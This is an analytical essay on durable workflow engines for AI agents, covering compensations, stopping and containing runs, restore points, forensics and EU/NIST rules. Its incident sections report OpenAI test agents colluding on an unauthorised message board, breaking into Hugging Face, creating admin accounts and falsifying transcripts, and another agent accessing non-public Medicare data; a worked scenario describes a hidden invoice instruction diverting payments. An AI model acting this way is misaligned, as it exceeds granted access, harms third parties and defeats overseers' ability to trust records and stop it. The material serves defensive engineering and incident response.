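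A model could write a compensation for a service when no developer has written one. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a cautious version of this for repairing large online services. One agent diagnoses the fault, and a second proposes a plan using seven permitted types of action. A fixed program checks the plan. If the program rejects it, it returns the reason, and the second agent may try up to three times. A third agent then reviews the accepted plan. Safety comes from the short list of actions and the fixed checks, so the company doesn't have to trust the model.

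This protection is harder to achieve for refunds. A refund request can have a valid form but the wrong amount, such as $50 for a $500 payment, or it can name the wrong one of two invoices from the same supplier. A fixed program could catch both errors by comparing the request with the recorded payment, but it would not catch a plan that takes the wrong kind of action, such as cancelling an order that the supplier has already shipped.

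Atomix, Cordon and DART all rely on rules that people wrote or reviewed, so their results don't include an error rate for compensations written by a model. Until that rate has been measured, it is better to have models draft compensations before deployment and a developer review and test each one. If a model has to improvise a compensation during a run, that compensation is a new external action that can do as much damage as the original, so it should need the same approval.

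### What simulated services leave out

In the Atomix experiments, the shop and the websites ran on the researchers' own machine, and the emails went to a test server that only stored them. This setup let the researchers count every mistake without harming anyone, but it also removed several things that make compensation difficult.

In these experiments, nobody outside the system acted on the results. Atomix can protect agents from each other if they all use it. When four agents tried to cancel and change the same orders at once, Atomix produced no conflicting changes in 100 runs, while a simpler method that locked an order only during each call averaged almost five per run. But a supplier that doesn't use Atomix won't wait for the transaction to commit before shipping the goods. DART can't track such outside actions either, because it can find dependent work only among the subtasks it records.

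Compensations also took almost no time. Atomix retried a failed call up to three times, waiting 50 milliseconds before the first retry and at most a second before the others. A bank refund, by contrast, may take days, so the workflow needs a timer that survives restarts, and the books have to show the $500 as money owed. If the supplier goes bankrupt in the meantime, a compensation that had looked certain fails.

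Partial refunds don't fit a test that counts each compensation as either done or failed. If the supplier returns $480 and keeps $20 as a handling fee, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss. The software should at least report that something is left over. In one test with artificial compensation failures, 43 of 600 transactions left something behind, and Atomix labelled all of them correctly. With labelling switched off, it reported 36 transactions as clean when they were not.

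Finally, the researchers could write a cancel function for any service they simulated, but real services often let a program place an order and then require a phone call or a form to cancel it. An employee then has to carry out the compensation, and the workflow has to wait for the outcome, as it did for the manager's approval.

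## Reports from systems in use and from incidents

Companies that run agents in production have published some accounts of routine operation, mainly about resuming runs, and some incident reports, mainly about noticing and stopping agents that took unwanted actions.

### From a job queue to recorded steps

Abnormal's agents carry out tens of thousands of security tasks a day. Its email classifier at first made a few model and tool calls per message. As models improved, the company let the agent gather more evidence, query more internal services and decide what to examine next. Runs became longer and could fail at more points.

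The agent received its work through Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. Each message represented a complete run, so a failed run had to restart from the first step. After a set number of failures, the message went to a "dead-letter queue" for engineers to investigate.

Kafka tracked the message but not the steps inside the run, so each team had to write increasingly complicated recovery code for its own agent. Abnormal compared several durable execution platforms and chose Temporal. The company runs the Temporal server itself, partly because some of its regulated deployments restrict where data may be stored. The agent's loop is now a workflow, and each model call, tool call or request to an internal service is a step that Temporal can retry separately.

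Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a run makes 50 calls, that failures are independent, and that the system gives up after three attempts. These are illustrative numbers, not Abnormal's:

| Failure rate per call | Runs abandoned when the whole run gets three attempts | Runs abandoned when each call gets three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.005% |
| 5% | 79% | 0.6% |

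Separate steps also let Abnormal handle failures differently depending on which service is down. The agent may have to withhold its verdict on the email if the service supplies essential evidence, but for a less important service it can try another source or continue with less information. Abnormal considers this choice part of the agent's correctness. Its product teams are responsible for how their agents behave, while a platform team keeps Temporal running, which is work that a small company may not want to take on.

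Abnormal uses Temporal but doesn't sell it, so its account deserves more weight than a vendor's claims about its own engine. The number of tasks per day shows only the scale of the operation, and a reader would need the share of runs that failed before and after the move to judge the improvement. An email classifier mostly reads, so repeating a run wastes model calls but rarely does damage. Abnormal recommends idempotency keys for steps that change external systems, but its experience with the classifier gives little evidence of whether an invoice agent would avoid paying twice.

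Lists of supported products are even weaker evidence. Temporal's list of integrations shows which agent frameworks a developer can combine with its engine, but not how many companies use these combinations or how well they work.

### A survey of reversed actions

Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue. Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building and governing agents, commissioned the survey, and the research firm Propeller Insights carried it out in May 2026. Kore.ai published the results in *The Kore.ai Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026) and announced them in a press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026). The two disagree about what the survey measured:

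| | Report | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the 79% | Share of consequential agent actions that people had to reverse | Share of respondents who have had to reverse an agent's action |
| Size of the companies | 1,001 to 5,000 employees | 2,000 or more employees |
| Where respondents came from | California, New York, Texas and Florida | The whole US, with a representative mix of regions |

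The two readings of the first row differ greatly. Suppose 100 companies each have agents that take 1,000 consequential actions. Under the report's reading, people had to reverse 79,000 of those 100,000 actions. The press release's reading would be true if 79 companies had reversed one action each. Wu and colleagues use the press release's reading, which is more plausible for a survey that asked managers about their companies.

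The stated precision is also doubtful. The press release gives a margin of error of 3.0 percentage points, but the report gives a sample size of 408, and a random sample of that size has a margin of up to 4.9 points. The press release also says that responses were representative of the US population for age, although all the respondents were between 34 and 50.

Neither document defines a reversal, which could range from correcting a phone number to recovering a payment. At most, the survey suggests that many managers at US companies with agents in production remember having to undo something an agent did. It gives no failure rate, and the 42% figure doesn't show how much revenue was lost or how the companies determined that an agent was the cause.

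### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, ran in isolated environments with some of the company's usual safeguards switched off. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

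According to the research organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The following timeline comes mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

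| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs exchange messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team observes both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't necessary |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brings down an internal software service | OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
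| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents start a new message board | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual account activity | OpenAI investigates |
| 20 July | | OpenAI stops the active ExploitGym runs, finds the connection and informs Hugging Face |
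| 23 July | | OpenAI reports the model family shut down and its weights locked |

Twenty-three days passed between the June alert and the decision to stop the tests. OpenAI had information that could have led it to stop the tests earlier, but that information didn't reach everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

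OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the company improved that system using lessons from the incident, so the estimate doesn't show how quickly the system would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

To stop the agents, OpenAI had to do more than end their runs. On 20 July, responders blocked ExploitGym from starting again, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version from the same model family, which it had missed earlier.

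The message board made stopping harder because an agent's posts stayed there after its run ended. METR found that many runs ended early on 12 July. By then, agents launched on 10 and 11 July had joined the board and could use what earlier agents had discovered.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to reconstruct the attack's timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events. The work took hours, when it would usually have taken days. The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained the attackers' commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

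OpenAI made the connection by comparing records with Hugging Face. Neither company's records alone had shown the whole attack. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts on the third visit, after METR pointed out gaps. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was still missing from the data.

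METR found that agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An investigator who treats a transcript as a complete account of a run could therefore be wrong about what the agent did.

METR didn't examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, and it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates of the internal alerts and the decision not to stop the run in June. Hugging Face's disclosure, which came out before OpenAI knew of the connection, independently supports the dates of the break-in.

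In OpenAI's first repair, in early July, the company rebuilt the software service, which also erased the message board. The repair resembled a rollback that leaves the cause in place, because when the tests resumed, the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. A new board appeared on 8 July, and more than 50 agents found it within a few hours of the first message.

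After 20 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Rebuilding was safer than restoring a recent snapshot, which could have brought back anything the agents had left on the machines.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Neither company could make the stolen information secret again. Replacing a credential is therefore a compensation, since it prevents further use but doesn't undo earlier use. The damage to customers seems to have been limited. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with the tests.

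OpenAI's description of the test environment doesn't mention a durable execution engine. If one had run the agents, its history would have given investigators an ordered record of every model answer and tool result, which would probably have made the reconstruction faster and more complete. Investigators would still have needed to check the record, because an engine stores whatever a tool returns, and an agent that controls the machine running the tool may be able to make it return a false result.

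A workflow engine probably wouldn't have stopped the agents any sooner. In June, responders had already traced the activity to a particular test, and staff advised against stopping it. Automatic recovery could even have hindered the responders in July. If someone shuts down a Temporal worker but leaves the run open, the server gives the unfinished step to another worker, so the responders would have had to cancel the runs.

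### The Medicare statistics portal

A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for almost eight weeks. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, gives this sequence:

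1. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.
2. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.
3. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the access after a review of "billions" of past test and training runs.
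4. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
5. The agency's security staff read the email the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
6. Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Of the 84 days between the access and the email, OpenAI therefore took 54 to find the problem and another 30 to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

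The government's systems also failed to detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an investigation into why.

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access, so by August there was probably nothing left to stop. The agency could delete the test file and repair the portal, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of the files and non-public statistics.

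It is unclear whether a durable engine ran this agent, but a shortage of records wasn't the main problem. OpenAI found the access by reviewing old runs, so it must have had usable records since June. A more complete history would have made little difference in the first 54 days unless a person or program had read it. It might have shortened the next 30 days by making the facts easier to confirm, although OpenAI could have sent an early warning while it was still investigating.

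A workflow could have paused the agent during the run if its developers had written a rule to do so after a website refused access. Such a rule works only if the workflow receives the refusal as a recognisable result. If the agent runs a script that makes hundreds of requests in a single step, the workflow may receive only the script's final output.

### Counting failures without counting runs

The Hugging Face attack became public because the victim noticed it, and the Medicare access became public because OpenAI searched its old records. Incidents that neither the victim nor the AI company notices are missing from the evidence. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.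 METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The 44 cases can't show how common the behaviour is without the total number of runs, and the count could rise just because more people are looking.

The Hugging Face investigation found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the tests used the message board. That is roughly 1% to 12% of the agents, but the test conditions were unusual. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its coding product could reduce attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of their level in the test setup. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than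 its experiments, and nobody outside the company has confirmed this result.

A rate is even harder to calculate from the "billions" of runs in OpenAI's later review. They include training runs, in which a model may behave differently than it does in a finished product, and the review covers only the kinds of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring could detect.

Investigators also depend on the companies they investigate. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

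Neither incident involved an agent that crashed and repeated a payment. Evidence of that kind of failure in use comes mainly from the public bug reports that Zheng and colleagues collected from 12 frameworks. A company that pays a supplier twice can usually settle the matter privately and has little reason to publish it, so the lack of well-documented cases doesn't show that such failures are rare.

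## What stopping, containing and recovering an agent require

Killing the process that runs an agent may not stop the agent, because a durable engine handles this as a crash. Temporal, for example, automatically resumes the run on another worker.

Killing every worker stops the agent only until a worker is available again. In the meantime, the runs stay open on the server, their timers keep running and managers' approvals keep arriving. If a colleague restarts a worker the next day for an unrelated reason, all the runs continue.

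According to Restate's *Graceful cancellations*, its engine also keeps retrying a run that can't make progress until someone fixes the problem or intervenes. Restate later added an option to pause a run after a set number of attempts. It gives a blocked API key as an example of a problem that endless retries can't solve, and notes that the retries can run up a bill. Endless retries also affect containment. If a company blocks an agent's key and later unblocks it, a run that is still retrying will carry on.

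An operator therefore has to change the status of the run in the engine's own records.

### Pausing, cancelling and terminating a run

Temporal can pause, cancel or terminate a run. Pausing holds the run in place so it can continue later. Cancelling sends the workflow a request to stop and lets its code clean up first, for instance by requesting a refund. Terminating closes the run immediately, without executing any more workflow code. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes termination as the fallback for a run that can't respond to a cancellation, perhaps because of a bug or a missing worker.

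| Part of the run | Pause | Cancel | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow code | Stops until someone unpauses the run | Receives the request and can clean up | Gets no chance to respond |
| Step that is already running | Continues | Receives the request only if it sends heartbeats | Receives a cancellation only if it sends heartbeats |
| Queued retry | Waits | Ends | Ends |
| Timer | Keeps running, but the workflow reacts only after the pause | Ends, unless the developer has shielded it | Ends with the run |
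| Child workflow | Continues | Receives a request too, unless the developer has shielded it | Terminates by default |

A heartbeat is a short message that a running step sends to show the server that it is still working. Temporal's *Activity Operations* explains that requests to interrupt a step reach its code through the heartbeat. A payment step without heartbeats therefore runs to its end under all three operations. In the forum thread *Difference between Cancel and Terminate in Workflow*, a user was surprised that a step received a cancellation error after its workflow was terminated, and was told that closing a workflow in any way cancels its steps. However, Temporal warns that a successful response means only that the server has accepted the request, not that the step has stopped.

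An approval can still arrive or expire while a run is paused. Suppose an operator pauses the invoice run while it waits for the manager. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* specifies that the server accepts signals during a pause and delivers them afterwards. If the manager hasn't heard about the incident and clicks "yes", the agent can pay as soon as someone unpauses the run. The seven-day limit also keeps running, so the request may expire. A cancellation takes effect only after the pause ends, whereas a termination works immediately.

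In Temporal, each pause applies to a single run. Its child workflows keep running, and schedules keep starting new runs. Temporal doesn't show when the last running step has finished, and pausing is still in pre-release. Cancelling scales better because an operator can cancel every run that matches a search.

When a parent workflow closes, Temporal terminates its child workflows by default, but a developer can choose to send them a cancellation request or leave them running instead (*Parent Close Policy*). A cancellation in Temporal spreads to the steps, timers and child workflows within the part of the code that it covers (*Interrupt a Workflow Execution*).

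A run's final status may also not show that it was cancelled. In the sample code in Temporal's *Cancellation*, a cancelled workflow cleans up and returns a normal result, so Temporal lists it as completed. An operator who counts only runs marked as cancelled would miss it.

Restate has similar controls, but they affect different parts of a run. According to Restate's *Managing Invocations*, cancelling a run also cancels all the calls it is waiting for, starting with the innermost. Each piece of code receives an error the next time it waits for a result, and can then compensate. Killing a run stops the same calls without any compensation.

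Neither operation affects one-way calls, whose result the run doesn't wait for, or delayed calls. If the invoice agent has scheduled a second instalment as a delayed call for next month, the payment will still go out even if the operator kills the run before then.

Restate's sample code for cancelling an order also shows that cleanup can run for a step that never happened. If the cancellation arrives during the payment, the payment finishes and the code then requests a refund. If it arrives just before the payment, the payment never starts, but the code still requests a refund. The refund function therefore has to recognise when there is nothing to refund.

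Terminating a run on Azure Durable Functions stops even less. The service queues the request with the run's other operations, so it doesn't take effect immediately. Steps and child workflows run to completion even if the parent is terminated. An operator has to stop each child separately and check that every run has reached the terminated state.

### A containment sequence for the invoice agent

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent that several suppliers have changed their bank accounts. On Tuesday morning, an accountant notices two payments to an account nobody recognises. Forty invoice runs are open on Temporal. The company could proceed like this:

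1. Block new steps by switching off the payment tool for all agents, stopping the schedules that start new runs, and pausing the open runs and their children.
2. Revoke the agents' credentials at the bank and at every other service they can reach.
3. Give running steps time to finish or time out, then terminate the runs and their children.
4. Copy the histories to a store that neither the agents nor the workers can change.
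5. List every external effect in the histories, including steps that have no recorded result.
6. Choose a restore point for each run.
7. Compare the list with the bank's records and settle the differences.
8. Resume a few runs with new credentials, and have a person approve every payment.

The block comes first because it works before anyone knows the cause. It should include a switch in the payment tool or in a gateway in front of it, because pausing 40 runs takes 40 operations. The last run could make a payment while the operator is still pausing the first.

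Some payments may already be in progress when the block takes effect. If a company makes λ payments per second and each takes d seconds, an average of λd are in progress at any moment. For 10,000 payments a day, spread evenly and taking two seconds each, the average is 10,000/86,400 × 2, or about 0.23, so the block usually comes too late for at most one payment. A step that runs a script for half an hour is a much bigger concern, because the script keeps running after the pause.

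Revoking the credentials stops such a script at the next service it contacts. It also makes useless any copies of a password that an agent has stored elsewhere, which no workflow command can reach. If the company revoked the credentials without blocking new steps, Temporal would keep retrying the failed payments by default, and those payments could go through once the company installed a new credential. One person can revoke the credentials while another blocks new steps. If the agent is emptying an account, the company should call the bank first.

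Pausing the runs before terminating them helps because a paused run can still record the result of a step that was already running, while a terminated run can't. Each attempt has a time limit of 30 seconds, so a short wait before termination may get the bank's last confirmations into the histories. The wait does little harm, since a payment step without heartbeats would have continued after a termination too.

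Termination is safer than cancellation here because the cleanup code might use the false bank details, for example by requesting a refund from the wrong account. The cleanup code would also need credentials that no longer work. For an ordinary bug, where the company trusts both the data and the cleanup code, cancellation is usually better.

The company copies the histories after the runs have stopped because an earlier copy would lack the last events. It shouldn't wait long, though, because the data may be deleted automatically. Microsoft's *Set autopurge retention policies for Durable Task Scheduler* describes a feature that deletes data from terminated runs but not from suspended ones. An operator in a hurry might also destroy the evidence by using Temporal's delete command to stop an agent, since the command terminates a running workflow and then removes its history.

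Responders also need their own log. Temporal records who paused or terminated a run and why, but pausing or resetting a single step leaves no event in the history. Any trace of that operation disappears when the step completes or the workflow closes.

The company chooses the restore point before the comparison with the bank because that point determines which payments the restored agent will have no record of. It has to settle those payments before an operator resets the Temporal run, because the reset starts a new run from the chosen point, even if the old run was paused.

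The comparison can turn up five combinations:

| History | Bank | Likely explanation | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Paid | A correct payment, or one to the false account | Keep it, or ask the bank to recall it |
| Scheduled, no result | Paid | The confirmation got lost | Record the payment before the run resumes |
| Scheduled, no result | Not paid | The request never arrived, or is still on its way | Get confirmation that it can't arrive later |
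| No entry | Paid | Someone used the credentials outside the engine | Widen the investigation |
| Paid | Not paid | The tool returned a false result, or someone changed the history | Check the tool and the stored record |

The fourth row is the reason to start from the bank's full list of transactions instead of looking up only the payments in the history.

When the runs resume, the idempotency keys made from invoice numbers still protect against repeated payments. But if the agent paid a real invoice into the false account, a person has to authorise a revised key for the correct payment, as with the mistaken $500 payment.

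### When the restore point is unsafe

Rolling back to just before the first bad payment may also restore what caused it. In the invoice run, event 1 contains the task and the invoice. If the hidden instruction is in the invoice, every later point in the history contains it too, so no reset within the run can remove it. The company would then have to start a new run with a clean copy of the invoice and a record of what the old run did.

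If the instruction arrived in the receipt at event 14, the run has clean points before that event. But after a restore to one of them, the agent will download the receipt and read the instruction again unless someone has removed or blocked the file.

The restore point has to come before the first contaminated input, which may be much earlier than the first harmful action. An agent could read a false account number and use it three weeks later. Anything the agent reads again after the restore also has to be clean.

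Memory outside the run makes recovery harder. Suppose the agent saved "Acme has a new bank account" in a long-term memory that all 40 runs share. Resetting one run leaves the false note in place, and the next lookup retrieves it again. The company has to correct the memory and find every run that read it, much as DART tracks which subtasks depend on a failed one. Continue-As-New can also carry the false information into a new run, because a summary written by a misled model may contain the false account number without the text it came from. Searching later runs for that text would then find nothing.

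A restore can also bring back authority that the company has withdrawn. According to a reply in the forum thread *Testing workflow reset*, Temporal by default reapplies all signals that arrived after the reset point. Suppose an operator resets the invoice run to a point before the first model call, and the model then requests $900 instead of $500. The simple invoice workflow doesn't match approvals to requests, so the manager's earlier approval (event 7 in the history) would approve the new payment.

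Operators can turn this off with a Temporal setting that reapplies no signals, and Mistral AI's *Resetting Workflows* documents a similar option. But leaving out all later signals is also risky, because one of them may have been the manager's message withdrawing the approval. Each approval therefore needs to name the exact request it covers, including the amount and the account. The payment step should check immediately before paying that the approval is still valid.

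This check needs a list of withdrawn approvals and credentials, stored where a rollback cannot change it. If the list is rolled back with the rest of the state, restoring a checkpoint from Monday also restores permissions withdrawn since Monday. ACRFence showed the same problem with single-use approvals, which became usable again after a restore.

Mistral advises resetting a run only after fixing the underlying problem, since the new run uses the latest version of the code. Azure's rewind function works only on runs that failed, so a company can't use it on a run it terminated during an incident.

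### Protecting histories and checkpoints

Every step in this sequence depends on the stored record, so the agent must not be able to change it. This is easiest to ensure when the record is on a separate server that the agent's tools can't access. DBOS and LangGraph can keep their records in the application's own database. If the invoice agent has a general database tool that can write to any table, a misled model could change its own history. The agent needs a separate database account that can't access the engine's tables.

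An append-only history doesn't protect against someone who controls the database. One common defence is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for every event. For event eᵢ, the fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Changing event 9 then changes every fingerprint from h₉ onward. If the company regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a system that neither the agent nor the database administrator can alter, it can detect a later change to any event the fingerprint covers. But the method can't show that an event was true when the engine recorded it, so the chain is still valid if a tool falsely reports a payment.

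Histories also hold sensitive material, such as bank details and anything the agent found in a file. If a developer passes a password to a step as an argument, it is stored in the history and may remain in copies and backups for months. It is better to pass the credential's name and have the step fetch the value when it runs. This also helps contain an agent, because a retry must fetch the current credential, which the company can withhold.

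Temporal lets workers encrypt arguments and results before sending them to the server, so someone who steals the server's database can't read them. The workers still need the key, so encryption gives little protection if the agent has taken over a worker. Investigators also need the key, preferably without depending on the machines they are investigating.

Deleting personal data conflicts with replay. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can in many cases require a company to erase their data. But if the company removes a supplier's name from the middle of a history, a running workflow may be unable to replay. The company can instead keep personal data in a separate store and put only a reference in the history, or encrypt each person's data with its own key and destroy that key when the data must be erased. Either way, a run that still needs the data will get stuck,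 so the company should finish or close that run before erasing the data.

During an incident, the company may have to keep data it would normally erase. The regulation has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, but they don't justify keeping every history forever. The copies made in step 4 need their own deletion date, or they will outlast the originals.

Checkpoint libraries can have security flaws. *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a high-severity flaw in LangGraph's checkpoint software that could let an attacker run code when the program loads a saved checkpoint. INCIBE lists versions 2.1.2 and below as affected, while GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package* lists versions before 3.0, which contains the fix.

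A related flaw followed in June 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes the flaw as exploitable only if an unauthorised person can change the stored checkpoints, and the correction as an additional layer of defence. The fix in version 3.0 came out seven months before this advisory, so a company that upgraded in 2025 has to check its version again.

After a break-in, responders have to consider whether the condition for the second flaw has been met, even if it seems unlikely in normal operation. Loading a checkpoint to find out what happened could run the attacker's code on the investigator's machine. Responders should update the library first and open suspect checkpoints on an isolated computer without credentials.

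### What the law and official guidance require

Two articles of the EU AI Act deal directly with stopping and recording an agent, but they apply only to AI systems the law classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the company using the system monitor how it operates. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months.

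Article 14 is about human oversight. The people responsible must be able, as appropriate, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Both articles were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An agent that decides who gets a loan is probably high-risk, while one that only pays supplier invoices probably isn't.

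A durable engine's history could supply much of the record that Article 12 requires, if the company keeps it long enough. If the engine deletes finished runs after 30 days, the company would need to export them before then. Using termination as the stop button is quick, but it may leave the system in an unsafe state, with a payment made but not entered in the books. A pause that lets the current payment finish, or a cancellation with tested cleanup code, seems closer to what Article 14 describes. Neither article requires a company to use a durable engine or to be able to roll back external effects.

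The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3) in April 2025. The guidance covers security incidents in general and is voluntary for private companies. It advises organisations to contain an incident and remove its cause, preserve the integrity and origin of the evidence, and check backups before restoring from them. These recommendations support the precautions in the sequence for the invoice agent, but they don't cover how to check a conversation for a hidden instruction or what to do about a payment that the restored agent has no record of.

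In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on the security of AI agents, including how far developers already use undo and rollback functions for an agent's unwanted actions. The request sets no standard for such functions and doesn't require anyone to provide them.

### Whether durable engines help with containment

The first argument for durable engines is that they let an operator tell what to stop. An ordinary agent is a process that may have moved, restarted or started other processes, whereas each run on a durable engine has an identifier. Restate points out that its identifiers stay valid through retries, crashes and new deployments, so an operator can still cancel a run that has changed machines several times. The engine can also list open runs, and its history shows which steps completed and which have an unknown outcome.

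Recorded steps are also a natural place for checks. OpenBox AI (2026) announced a product that evaluates each step and signal in a Temporal workflow before it takes effect, and can allow it, block it, halt the run or ask a person. This would let a company block payments across many runs with one policy change. The announcement is a press release and includes no test results. Like any such check, the product can control only what passes through the engine, not the separate actions inside a script.

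Critics can reply that an engine makes a compromised agent more persistent. The engine's history preserves a bad instruction that an ordinary process would lose in a crash. Anyone who gains permission to send commands to the engine could start a run that sleeps for a month, and restarting every machine in the company wouldn't remove it. The engine's server is also an attractive target, since it can hold every agent's conversations and control what the agents do next.

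These objections are serious, but most also apply to the alternatives. A job queue also restarts failed work, and an agent that waits three weeks for a delivery has to store its state somewhere. For such agents, a company is choosing between an engine with a list of runs and a stop command, and several homemade stores that may have neither. The objections are stronger for a coding assistant whose turns last 45 seconds. Ending the process and revoking its credentials may be enough, and a permanent history is one more thing to protect, with little benefit.

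An engine therefore helps with containment mainly when payments and other consequential actions must go through it and the operators know what keeps running after a stop command. A company can test both before an incident, for example by starting 40 runs against a simulated bank, ordering them to stop at a random moment, and counting the payments that arrive afterwards. The test should include a restart of all the workers and last longer than the longest timer or delayed call, with the clock sped up if necessary.
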